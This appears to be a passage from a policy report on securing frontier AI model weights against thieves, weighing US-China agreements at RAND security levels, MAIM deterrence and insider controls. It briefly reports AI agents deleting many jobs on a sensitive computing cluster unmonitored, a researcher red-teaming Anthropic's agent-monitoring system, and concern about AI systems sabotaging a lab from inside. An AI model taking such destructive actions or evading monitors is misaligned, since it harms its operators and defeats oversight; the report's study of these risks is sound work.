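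Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the models it expects to build next, unless the strongest states join a credible regime first. By that standard, the lower tier is not enough. But this is only a recommendation. Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to carry out the plan in the middle column of the table, not to reach SL4 or to pause until it does.

That plan falls short of the threshold in some respects. Anthropic updated its public roadmap of safety goals in October 2026. Its broadest security goal is to make a "strong majority" of a long list of improvements by July 1, 2027, nearly eight months after the filing. It aims by January 1 to have central records of all critical AI development and to use AI to search them for spies and disloyal employees. The company warns in the roadmap that it cannot promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

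Progress on isolated networks, which SL5 requires and SL4 partly prepares for, has been mixed. In May, Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work. It had done little on the corresponding physical security, but it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to work on new protections, and that its chief executive left open a longer delay. The company said it wanted better safeguards against unauthorised hacking, which is not the same as reaching SL4.

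A single, permanent SL3 floor therefore looks unsuitable. The same model family could need SL3 one year, when it mainly helps amateurs, and SL4 the next, when it speeds up research. An agreement could allow for this by tying the required level to what a model can do, as Anthropic's table does. If competition keeps individual labs from adopting SL4, an agreement could remove that obstacle for all of them at once. Labs might therefore want to use the talks to raise the floor, even if their governments preferred to leave room for spying.

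### Other developers' attackers

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's by early 2026. Few of these companies say which attackers they mean to stop.

Google DeepMind is the clearest exception, because its Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. The 2025 versions recommend SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google DeepMind therefore recommended less security than the lower tier for the models that most concern people worried about terrorists. It agreed with Anthropic that automated research calls for SL4. It also cautioned that one company's security benefits society much less if other companies don't match it.

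xAI stated the lower tier almost in so many words. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 aims for security that would stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. It sets no comparable goal for states.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security practices for models with "High" capability, including layered defences, tight access controls and independent audits, but doesn't tie them to a RAND level. For "Critical" models, OpenAI would halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, only a small research team would have access to a high-risk model, which would be protected against hacking and theft, but the framework doesn't specify how capable an attacker this protection should stop. Meta would stop developing a critical-risk model.

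In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments that cover data and infrastructure security in general terms. Several of these companies publish the weights of their best models, so a security floor in China would matter mainly for unreleased models and any that companies decide to keep closed.

China has an official scale of attackers, though it is not specific to AI. Its national standard for graded cybersecurity protection, GB/T 22239, requires level 3 systems to withstand organised outside groups with fairly rich resources, and level 4 systems to withstand hostile state-level organisations. The boundary between these levels is close to the one between RAND's SL3 and its higher levels. Negotiators would therefore not have to introduce the distinction to Chinese officials, but they would have to check whether China's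 level 3 and RAND's SL3 require similar measures.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have been more cautious than companies about naming attackers. The European Union comes closest to naming them in the safety and security chapter of its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it must set a security goal and specify which attackers it covers. These must include outside non-state attackers, insiders and any others the developer expects given what its models can do.

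The code therefore requires developers to defend against the lower tier's attackers but lets them judge whether to defend against states. A company with a very capable model would struggle to argue that it expected no interest from foreign intelligence, but the code doesn't specify how strong an attack the company must withstand. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

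California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by describing SL2 practices and following them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, similarly requires developers to publish and follow a framework, but gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents, less time than California allows.

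How the law defines an incident could greatly affect efforts to track theft. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident if the theft results in death or injury. A quiet theft by an intelligence service might never meet that test. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal framework in which any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights would count, with no need to show harm. Under such a rule, a government would learn early of thefts from its own labs, if the labs noticed them.

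Neither American state requires the lower tier, and the EU requires it only in general terms. An agreement on SL3 would therefore require both countries to create new duties, probably backed by a technical standard. In the United States, the state laws would at least give inspectors a published description to compare with what they found.

### What labs have shown

The evidence from 2026 is more detailed than the outside estimates of labs' security levels, but it is mainly about Anthropic and comes mostly from the company itself.

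According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report lists ten controls protecting its model weights. They include limits on how fast data can leave, approval by two people for access to weights, a list of permitted programs, hardware security keys, and hourly renewal of logins for the most privileged cloud accounts. Several match RAND's SL3 benchmark, and the limit on outgoing data is a step toward SL4. The report attaches caveats to six of the ten controls, but the public version hides the caveats and doesn't identify the six, so readers can't tell how well the controls work.

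Anthropic reports that, in the security effort that began in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new product features and set conditions for each team to meet before returning to its old job. It also cut the number of people and programs with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These are basic defences against the attackers that ASL-3 covers. Anthropic still had this much to do almost a year after it adopted the standard, which suggests that the requirements of ASL-3 kept changing, or that the first version had gaps, as the company had predicted.

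Critics doubted that Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company's promise to stop corporate espionage teams must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose staff may be able to reach the machines that run Claude. The dispute depends partly on whether such staff count as outside spies, whom ASL-3 covers, or as insiders with special access, whom it excludes. An international standard with the same wording would raise the same question.

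Two incidents tested Anthropic's defences unintentionally. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they had access to for roughly two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. In the second incident, AI agents working for an employee deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's AI use or the agents, and it found out because of the damage, which a careful thief would try to avoid causing.

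The first incident revealed a weakness at a supplier but did not reach the model weights. The second shows that an insider could have worked unobserved in a sensitive place. Neither establishes whether a determined criminal syndicate could have stolen a model.

Deliberate tests by outsiders have so far concentrated on whether AI agents can escape notice, rather than whether people can steal model weights. For example, a METR researcher spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. A published trial in which a team with an OC3 budget spent several months trying to copy a model would be much better evidence of SL3 than any company's list of controls.

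The security target may also be getting harder to meet. Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing sites run by providers with uneven security, and expects attackers' abilities to improve faster than defences. It also thinks its own precautions make stealing the weights more attractive, because stricter customer checks and better protection against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities in other ways.

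## Why might rival states agree to stop at the lower tier?

AI companies mostly stop short of SL5 because it is slow, expensive and partly unproven. Governments have further reasons to stop short, because their spies benefit when a rival's labs are insecure, and officials who helped the rival build better defences might have to reveal what their own spies can do. An agreement to defend only against criminals, terrorists and disloyal employees would largely avoid both problems, and neither government wants those attackers to succeed.

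### A danger that both states share

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Four participants wrote essays on whether the United States and China could cooperate against non-state actors who misuse AI. Chan argues in *AI risks from non-state actors* that they could because, even as rivals, both are possible targets of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. He proposes common safety guidelines for AI models, sharing information about people who try to misuse them, and an emergency hotline.

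One purpose of common guidelines is to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker picks the least restrictive model in either country. Thieves can similarly pick the least secure lab. A terrorist group that wants a frontier model has little reason to care which country it comes from, so if American labs reach SL3 and Chinese labs don't, the group will try the Chinese ones. The United States would still be in danger from whatever the group did with the model. Each government therefore has a reason to want better security at its rival's labs, at least against this kind of thief.

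Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese participants, argues that the two countries should limit non-state actors' access to the most dangerous AI capabilities without trying to limit each other's development, an aim that closely fits the lower tier. Zheng compares this with nuclear non-proliferation, which kept weapons from terrorists through controls on materials, duties on governments to regulate their own institutions, and a consensus among the major powers that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. The essay warns that the comparison is imperfect because AI is cheap, easy to copy and already in commercial use. Unreleased frontier weights are closer to the nuclear case than most AI is, since only a few organisations have them and each knows where its copies are, but this is no longer true once somebody steals a copy.

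The four essays are mainly about the misuse of models that people can already use, and none proposes a security standard for labs. But guidelines on what a model may help with achieve little if terrorists can steal the model and remove its safeguards, so the shared interest that Chan and Zheng describe extends to protecting the weights.

Qi Haotian, another Chinese participant, agrees that cooperation is achievable but cautions that state and non-state domains "are not insulated from one another". Models, data, cloud services and skilled people move between them, and private companies often link the two. Qi concludes that promises between governments are not enough and that companies and researchers have to take part. This overlap also complicates a lower-tier agreement, because the same employee or cloud provider may be useful to state spies as well as to the criminals and terrorists that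 governments agree to stop.

Qi also wants cooperation to be specific, gradual and compatible with economic development. A security floor is specific, and governments could introduce it in steps. Whether it is compatible with development depends on its cost, especially for smaller labs that would struggle to pay for SL3.

Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, the most sceptical of the four, finds Chan's proposals sensible but doubts that they are enough. He expects such efforts to work only if the major powers act with shared purpose and don't use advanced technologies against each other. A lower-tier agreement wouldn't meet those conditions, because both governments would expect the spying to continue. In Hass and Chan's interview *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, from before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Chan says, however, that reducing shared risks doesn't require broad trust or strategic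 alignment. There is some precedent for this, since the two countries have worked together on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs while spying on each other, though Chan describes that cooperation as limited.

### Lower costs and fewer secrets

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend roughly the lower tier for AI labs. They would protect weights against well-resourced terrorists and against insiders with ideological motives, but not against the most capable states, because stronger protection would take time, make labs less competitive, cause them to lose talented staff, and risk escalation with rival states.

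The first three are disadvantages for the lab. A company that spends years moving its research onto isolated networks may fall behind one that doesn't, and strict vetting would exclude many of the foreign researchers it wants to hire. An agreement on SL5 could reduce the competitive disadvantage by applying to everyone, but labs would still lose the time and the researchers.

Cooperation at the lower tier also requires governments to tell each other less. RAND has already published its SL3 benchmark, so American and Chinese officials could discuss two-person approval or restricted interfaces without revealing secrets. But to help a Chinese lab withstand American intelligence, American officials would have to explain which of their own methods the lab's defences failed to stop. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that the advice was incomplete or that the recommended equipment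 contained a backdoor.

Higher-tier cooperation could also weaken intelligence gathering outside AI. If an American agency reported a flaw in a Chinese lab's equipment, it might lose access to every ministry that uses the same equipment. Lower-tier cooperation carries a similar risk, since a warning about a criminal gang may reveal how an agency was watching it. But the agency can choose which warnings to give, and losing access to a gang usually matters less than losing access to a government.

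### Why states might want labs that spies can enter

The fourth reason Hendrycks and colleagues give, the risk of escalation, leads to a more ambitious argument that the labs' vulnerability is itself useful, because it may help prevent a war over superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).

The argument starts from the fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others. Rivals could not rely on its promises to behave well, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded. They would first spy on it, then might sabotage it covertly, attack it openly through computer networks and finally bomb its data centres. If each state knows that the others can do this, none has much reason to seek dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

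MAIM requires a state to be able to see what its rival is doing and disrupt it, and very good security would take away both abilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible ways to govern AI, treats both as conditions of stability. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the situation with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles so that neither could attack without fearing retaliation. They suggest that states might reach similar understandings not to fortify their AI projects.

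Overly strong cyber defences could make a conflict more violent. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A government that could otherwise have corrupted a training run would have to choose between bombing a data centre and doing nothing. For this reason, Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists not pursuing "cybersecurity level 5" as an option for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence.

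Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China might stay competitive by stealing American models even if its own industry could not keep up. If it expected to remain close behind, it would have less reason to fear domination or to attack. A commenter defending MAIM below the article calls stealing model weights arguably a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Delaney notes, however, that China has less computing power, so it might not be competitive even with the same models.

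These two arguments depend on different kinds of insecurity. A spy may need only a few documents or one well-placed source to learn whether a rival is about to automate its research, but keeping up by theft requires the whole weight file. A lab that tightly limits outgoing data could therefore prevent copying yet remain visible enough for deterrence. Sabotage requires a third kind of access, the ability to change or damage something inside the lab. MAIM is a reason to avoid SL5, but it doesn't show that SL3 is better than SL4 for protecting weights.

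### Whether spying would keep the peace

Critics of MAIM doubt that spies could see enough to judge a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres are visible but don't reliably show how close a state is to superintelligence. Better algorithms can matter as much, and they were part of the reason the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. A state might miss a breakthrough and let a rival gain a decisive advantage, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a superintelligence project and start a needless conflict.

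Spying can also cause the alarm it is supposed to reduce. Arnold notes that botched spy missions almost led to dangerous escalation during the Cold War, and that monitoring a rival's progress differs little from stealing the secrets needed to overtake it. The victim may not be able to tell which the intruder intended. He also thinks American labs are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, because China places fewer limits on domestic surveillance and its leading firms have close ties to the government. If so, an American lab might be more open to spies than a Chinese lab with the same SL3 measures, which would make the agreement worse for the United States.

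MAIM also needs a point at which sabotage becomes justified. Hendrycks has proposed, as an example, the point at which AI research is fully automated, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by David Abecassis, objects that this point comes too late, is hard to monitor from abroad and can be approached in small steps. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement about its research threshold illustrates the difficulty. The announcement rested partly on a forecast, so a foreign government would have had to decide whether that forecast crossed its line.

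Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. In two tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects slowed but continued. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state giving up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

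Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that deterrence can work with ambiguous limits, as it does for cyberattacks on power grids, and that most projections give rivals months or years to react to automated research. They add that even a threat that fails to stop a project would force its owner to spend resources on hardening it, and that an owner who did so while refusing to negotiate would reveal something about its intentions. But if rivals treat SL5 construction as evidence of a bid for dominance, a lab that only wants to protect its model from theft could provoke an attack.

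Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be disempowered if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months through attacks, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but even someone who finds each step likely can reasonably doubt that all three would happen.

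Some evidence also suggests that poor security makes conflict more likely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes games in which players act as states and companies competing to build advanced AI. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the games. The paper identifies failure to prevent it as one of the most likely triggers of conventional or nuclear war late in a race. The games can't establish how real governments would behave, but the players didn't always tolerate the theft of a model for the sake of stability.

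Two of MAIM's original critics have since proposed making AI projects more resilient. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to strengthen its AI industry against disruption and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that it could survive temporarily falling behind. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war. Under either approach, the United States would have much less reason to leave its labs vulnerable.

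The security specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets first in importance, ahead of every technical measure. An American government that followed their advice might still sign an agreement with China on stopping criminals, but would be unlikely to accept Chinese theft as part of it.

### An example with invented numbers

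The state with better models has more to lose from spying, so the two governments don't have the same interest in it. A simple calculation shows how this affects what each would accept. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Let *q* be the expected number of thefts a year by non-state groups, from labs in either country. Each such theft costs both states 100. Let *s* be the expected number of thefts a year by each state from the other. The leader loses 40 when the laggard robs it and gains 5 when it robs the laggard. The laggard loses 5 when robbed and gains 30 when it robs the leader. The yearly payoffs are therefore:

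- Leader: −100*q* − 40*s* + 5*s* = −100*q* − 35*s*
- Laggard: −100*q* − 5*s* + 30*s* = −100*q* + 25*s*

The next table applies these formulas to three arrangements. It assumes that lower-tier measures stop most non-state thefts but few state ones.

| Arrangement | *q* | *s* | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.10 | 0.50 | −27.5 | 2.5 |
| Both at the lower tier | 0.02 | 0.45 | −17.75 | 9.25 |
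| Both at the upper tier | 0.01 | 0.05 | −2.75 | 0.25 |

Both states would sign an agreement to stop at the lower tier because both prefer it to no agreement. The leader would like the upper tier even more, but the laggard would rather have no agreement than the upper tier, which would end nearly all of its profitable spying.

The laggard's consent depends on how much the lower tier interferes with its spies. With *q* at 0.02, its payoff is −2 + 25*s*, which exceeds the 2.5 it gets without an agreement only if *s* is above 0.18. The agreement can therefore reduce spying (*s*) from 0.50 to 0.18, or by 64 percent, before the laggard is better off refusing. This limit matters because SL3 measures would obstruct spies as well as criminals. If RAND's most optimistic experts were right that such measures could stop every attacker, a laggard with these payoffs would refuse to sign.

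A security floor also lets the leader adopt the upper tier alone. Suppose it does so while the laggard stays at the lower tier, and that half of all non-state thefts come from each country's labs. Then *q* is 0.015, the laggard steals from the leader 0.05 times a year, and the leader steals from the laggard 0.45 times a year. The leader's payoff rises to −1.25, its best result so far, and the laggard's falls to −2.25. The laggard would have signed expecting spying to continue, and would end up worse off than with no agreement.

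The leader's rival would still have a reason to keep its own labs at the lower tier, since dropping that protection would bring back thefts by non-state actors and reduce its payoff further, to −6.5. But it might refuse to sign unless the leader promised not to go higher. A government would find such a promise hard to defend at home, because it would leave the country's own companies exposed to foreign spies.

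The leader may stay at the lower tier out of self-interest. Moving alone to the upper tier improves its payoff by 16.5, but that figure leaves out the money, delay and lost staff that the extra security would involve. If these outweigh the gain, the leader will stay where it is. Much of the upper tier is also currently unavailable for ordinary frontier development. The lower tier could therefore last for some years, but become less stable as SL5 gets cheaper.

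The danger of war could have a similar effect. Suppose the leader would lose 1,000 from a military strike on its data centres. It gains 15 when both countries move from the lower tier to the upper one, so the move would not be worthwhile if it raised the yearly chance of a strike by more than 1.5 percentage points. The leader's choice therefore depends on whether hardened labs would make a strike more likely, as MAIM's supporters think, or insecure ones would, as its critics think.

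The two states could also bargain. If both move from the lower tier to the upper one, the laggard loses 9 and the leader gains 15, so the leader could compensate the laggard, perhaps by relaxing its controls on chip exports, and still come out ahead. But rivals often reject such exchanges because each cares about its position relative to the other as well as its own gains.

### Open-weight models and distillation

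A security floor would do little good if terrorists could download an equivalent model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, makes this objection to restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep these capabilities from malicious users.

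Open-weight models are close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. In October, *Open-weight models*, a tracker run by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap for cyber at 6 to 7 months.

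The measured gap depends on the tests used. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its index of general capability in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may better reflect the gap on unfamiliar tasks.

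These models also lack effective safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that, in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible weapons uses. A terrorist who needs only last spring's capabilities can use one of these models instead of breaking into a lab.

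For the newest abilities, a security floor mainly delays criminals' access. If open models are six months behind, preventing a theft keeps a capability from criminals for up to six months after its release. Defenders can use that time to prepare for a biological threat, or use the same model to find and repair flaws. The delay may be longer for unreleased models. Published estimates of the gap usually measure the time from one release to another, but a thief inside a lab could take a model months before its release or one that the lab never intends to sell.

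Six months may be too short to prepare some defences. Epoch AI reported in late October that an open model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Software companies can respond by shipping fixes faster. Protecting a population against a new disease usually takes much longer, so a delay of a few months would help less.

The example with invented numbers can include this objection. Open models cause harm with or without an agreement, so that harm doesn't affect the choice. But they reduce the additional damage from stealing a closed model. If that damage falls from 100 to 50, the laggard accepts the lower tier only if *s* stays above 0.34, rather than 0.18. If it falls below about 16, the laggard has no reason to sign even when *s* is 0.45. Open models therefore gradually weaken the case for a floor and make the laggard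 less willing to give up any spying for it.

The gap between open and closed models may not keep closing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) attributes the gap's long-term path more to economics than to technical ability. Companies with closed models have revenue to reinvest and may be able to train directly on feedback from their users. Governments could also widen the gap by restricting the release of the most dangerous open models.

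China's position on open models is unsettled. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which overtook Anthropic's best public model on a coding leaderboard within a day. President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI at a conference the next day but also warned about the pace of AI, and The Wire China suggests that limits on open models may now be necessary. If Chinese companies kept more of their best models closed, there would be more models for a security floor to protect.

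Some researchers would start cooperation with open models. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China in June 2026, call them unusually promising because anyone can download and test them. Neither government would have to admit the other's inspectors to a lab. Common standards for open releases and a security floor for closed models would support each other, since criminals can get around either one alone.

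Distillation also spreads a closed model's abilities, but it helps rival companies more than terrorists. Whoever does it still needs chips, engineers and a model to train, and the lab can watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Terrorists benefit mainly if a company publishes the weights of a model it trained this way.

Distillation could make a lower-tier agreement easier by giving the laggard another way to catch up. Suppose distillation already provides half of what the laggard would gain from stealing weights, so that each theft is worth 15 instead of 30. The laggard's payoff without an agreement falls to −5, compared with 2.5 at the lower tier and −0.5 at the upper one. It would now accept either tier, and the 0.18 threshold no longer applies. A laggard that had lost access to distillation would be more reluctant to sign any agreement that obstructed its spies.

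## Can a lab stop bribed employees without also stopping recruited spies?

A lower-tier agreement suits both governments only if it keeps out most criminals but still leaves their own spies some access. Employees make this difficult, because a gang and a foreign intelligence service that want the same model will approach the same people, and any restrictions the lab places on those people will obstruct both.

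RAND's OC3 category includes insiders as senior as a leading member of the research team, so SL3 has to protect the weights even from people whose job is to work with them.

### Where criminal and state recruiters differ

The table gives RAND's scores for five ways of reaching a model's weights through people. A score of 1 means at most a 20 percent chance of success against an average technology company with basic defences, and each extra point raises that maximum by 20 percentage points.

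| Method | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Threatening an employee | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting permission from the organisation's leaders, often secretly | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Preparing someone to get a job at the organisation | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Putting pressure on the organisation, for example as an investor | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A crime syndicate is about as likely to succeed with a bribe or a threat as a routine state operation is. States have a clear advantage only in methods that take long preparation or institutional power. OC3 attackers score only 1 on placing candidates and on using hostile investors, so SL3 has to address bribery and extortion but not those two methods. The scores are rough because the experts' views on human intelligence operations varied widely.

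Even the employee may not know who the recruiter works for. RAND notes that a recruiter can pose as anyone and choose a story to suit the target. If an employee believes AI is advancing too fast, a foreign service can present the theft as a way to slow it down. It can also ask for a small favour first, then threaten to expose the employee for doing it. A lab that catches and questions this employee might get an honest but wrong answer about who was behind the theft.

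### What each control does

The next table lists the main insider controls in RAND's benchmarks. The last column gives a judgement on whether a state's recruit would find each control easier to defeat than a gang's recruit would.

| Control | At SL3 | Added at SL4 | Does the recruiter matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | At most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies | No lower cap | A little: a state can spend longer finding a willing person |
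| Approval by several people | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; several, including a senior executive, approve each full copy | A delay of, for example, 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access | Yes: a state can recruit more people |
| Restricted interfaces | No direct reading of the weight file outside an isolated network | Hardware limits on all continuous outgoing data | Somewhat: a state can wait longer |
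| Logging | Staff regularly review records of sensitive actions | Hardware stops anyone from editing the records | A little: a state can help its recruit to escape punishment |
| Anomaly detection | Automatic alerts for unusual activity | Alerts for anything outside a small set of understood uses | Somewhat: a state can train its recruit to look normal |
| Vetting | Background checks for all; extensive screening every six months for people with sensitive access | A stricter reliability programme, with counterintelligence help if possible | Yes: a state can prepare a recruit years in advance |
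| Integrity tests | None | Occasional tests of employees' honesty | A little: a state can prepare its recruit for them |

Restricted interfaces do the most to make a single recruit less useful. Under one of RAND's options, researchers can run any code on the weights, but each might get only 1 gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND advises labs to assume that a tenth of the file or less could be enough for a thief, since a compressed or partial copy may still work well. Copying a tenth would take one person about eight years, or ten people working together ten months.

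A gang that plans over several months can't wait eight years and would struggle to recruit ten researchers. A top-priority state operation has years and a much larger budget, but the model might be obsolete before the copy was finished. The interface therefore hinders both, and the state keeps an advantage mainly because it can recruit more people.

Requiring several people to approve a copy works in a similar way. In an invented example, 20 employees can copy the weights, and each has a 5 percent chance of accepting a bribe. A gang that can approach only two of them has about a 10 percent chance of recruiting at least one. If copying requires two corrupt employees, the gang must recruit both, and its chance falls to 0.25 percent. An intelligence service that approaches all 20 has a 64 percent chance of recruiting at least one and a 26 percent chance of recruiting at least two.

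In this example, requiring a second person cuts the gang's chance by a factor of 39 and the service's by a factor of about 2.4. The real gap between the two is probably smaller, because a service could hardly approach 20 people without one of them reporting it. The rule also fails if an honest colleague approves requests without reading them.

Logs and alerts work partly through fear of punishment. RAND wants employees to know that the lab monitors their use of the weights, and suggests that labs warn them of prosecution for tampering. The warning should deter someone who hopes to spend a bribe at home, but may not deter someone whom a foreign government has promised a new life abroad. An alert can also arrive after the weights have left the lab, too late to undo the theft. Limits on copying therefore matter more than records of who copied.

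The effectiveness of vetting depends more than that of other controls on who recruited the employee. A background check may expose a false identity or a criminal record, and repeated screening may reveal sudden debts. Neither reliably shows that a foreign intelligence service recruited someone at university, which a lab may learn only from its government's counterintelligence agency. RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore includes a programme comparable to the US Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons. It also includes integrity tests, although RAND is unsure how well they predict behaviour and values them mainly as a deterrent.

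Colleagues can help at either level. According to a US Defense Department report that RAND cites, in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. SL3 therefore includes training in what to report and how.

SL3 mainly limits what one employee can do, while SL4 requires labs to put much more effort into finding out whom the employee works for. Governments that wanted their spies to still be able to infiltrate labs would therefore prefer labs to stop at SL3. Their recruits would be more likely to stay hidden but would still face the limits on copying.

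### Anthropic's two kinds of insider

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard resembles the lower tier but covers fewer insiders. Unlike RAND, it separates basic from sophisticated insider risk. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy defined basic insider risk as coming from people without access to the systems that process model weights. Sophisticated insider risk comes from people who have lasting access to these systems or can request temporary access. "Sophisticated" therefore refers to a person's access, so a junior engineer with the right permissions would count.

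Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on May 14, 2025, shortly before the company first applied ASL-3. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised, so the standard no longer covered a researcher with access who took a bribe from a gang.

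Anthropic gave a different reason for each kind of model that required ASL-3. For models that could help amateurs make weapons, it was mainly worried about many people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards for almost any request) than through theft. It also argued that the few employees able to steal the model did not change the risk much. For models that could do a junior researcher's work, it was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which generally does not require stolen weights.

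The first reason is a weak basis for an agreement about terrorists. Having fewer potential thieves makes theft less likely, but a single thief could give the model to a terrorist group or publish it. The company also can't recall stolen weights, though it can fix a jailbreak once it finds one.

The distinction also fails when a criminal group bribes someone with access. ASL-3 is supposed to stop organised crime groups, but it does not cover the employees they would most want to bribe. Anthropic could class the same theft as a criminal attack, which it promised to prevent, or as the act of a sophisticated insider, which it did not. A company may reasonably limit its promises like this. Two governments that wanted to keep models from criminals could not, because gangs would still have their best way to steal the models. The governments would need RAND's broader definition, which includes the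 senior researcher.

Anthropic still planned controls on the employees it excluded from the standard. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists the measures it was planning for ASL-3 in October 2024. It intended to end permanent high-level access to the weights and to grant temporary access only with a stated reason and another employee's approval. It also planned several levels of clearance, research tools that gave no direct access to the weights, and fake weight files as traps. These measures would obstruct a bribed researcher, although the company did not promise to stop one.

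thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February 2026 rewrite, reports that security must now protect against insider threats. Yet the company's August risk report still put sophisticated insiders out of scope.

### What real cases show about sponsors

Public records include cases of bribery by criminals, fake job applicants working for a state, and engineers who had no sponsor or whose sponsor was uncertain. None of the six cases in the table involves a confirmed theft of model weights, and the accounts of the xAI and OpenAI cases are allegations.

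| Case | Access | Sponsor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2020 | An employee at the Nevada factory who could have installed malicious software | Criminals, through a Russian visitor who offered $1 million | The employee reported the offer; the FBI arrested the visitor, who pleaded guilty in 2021 |
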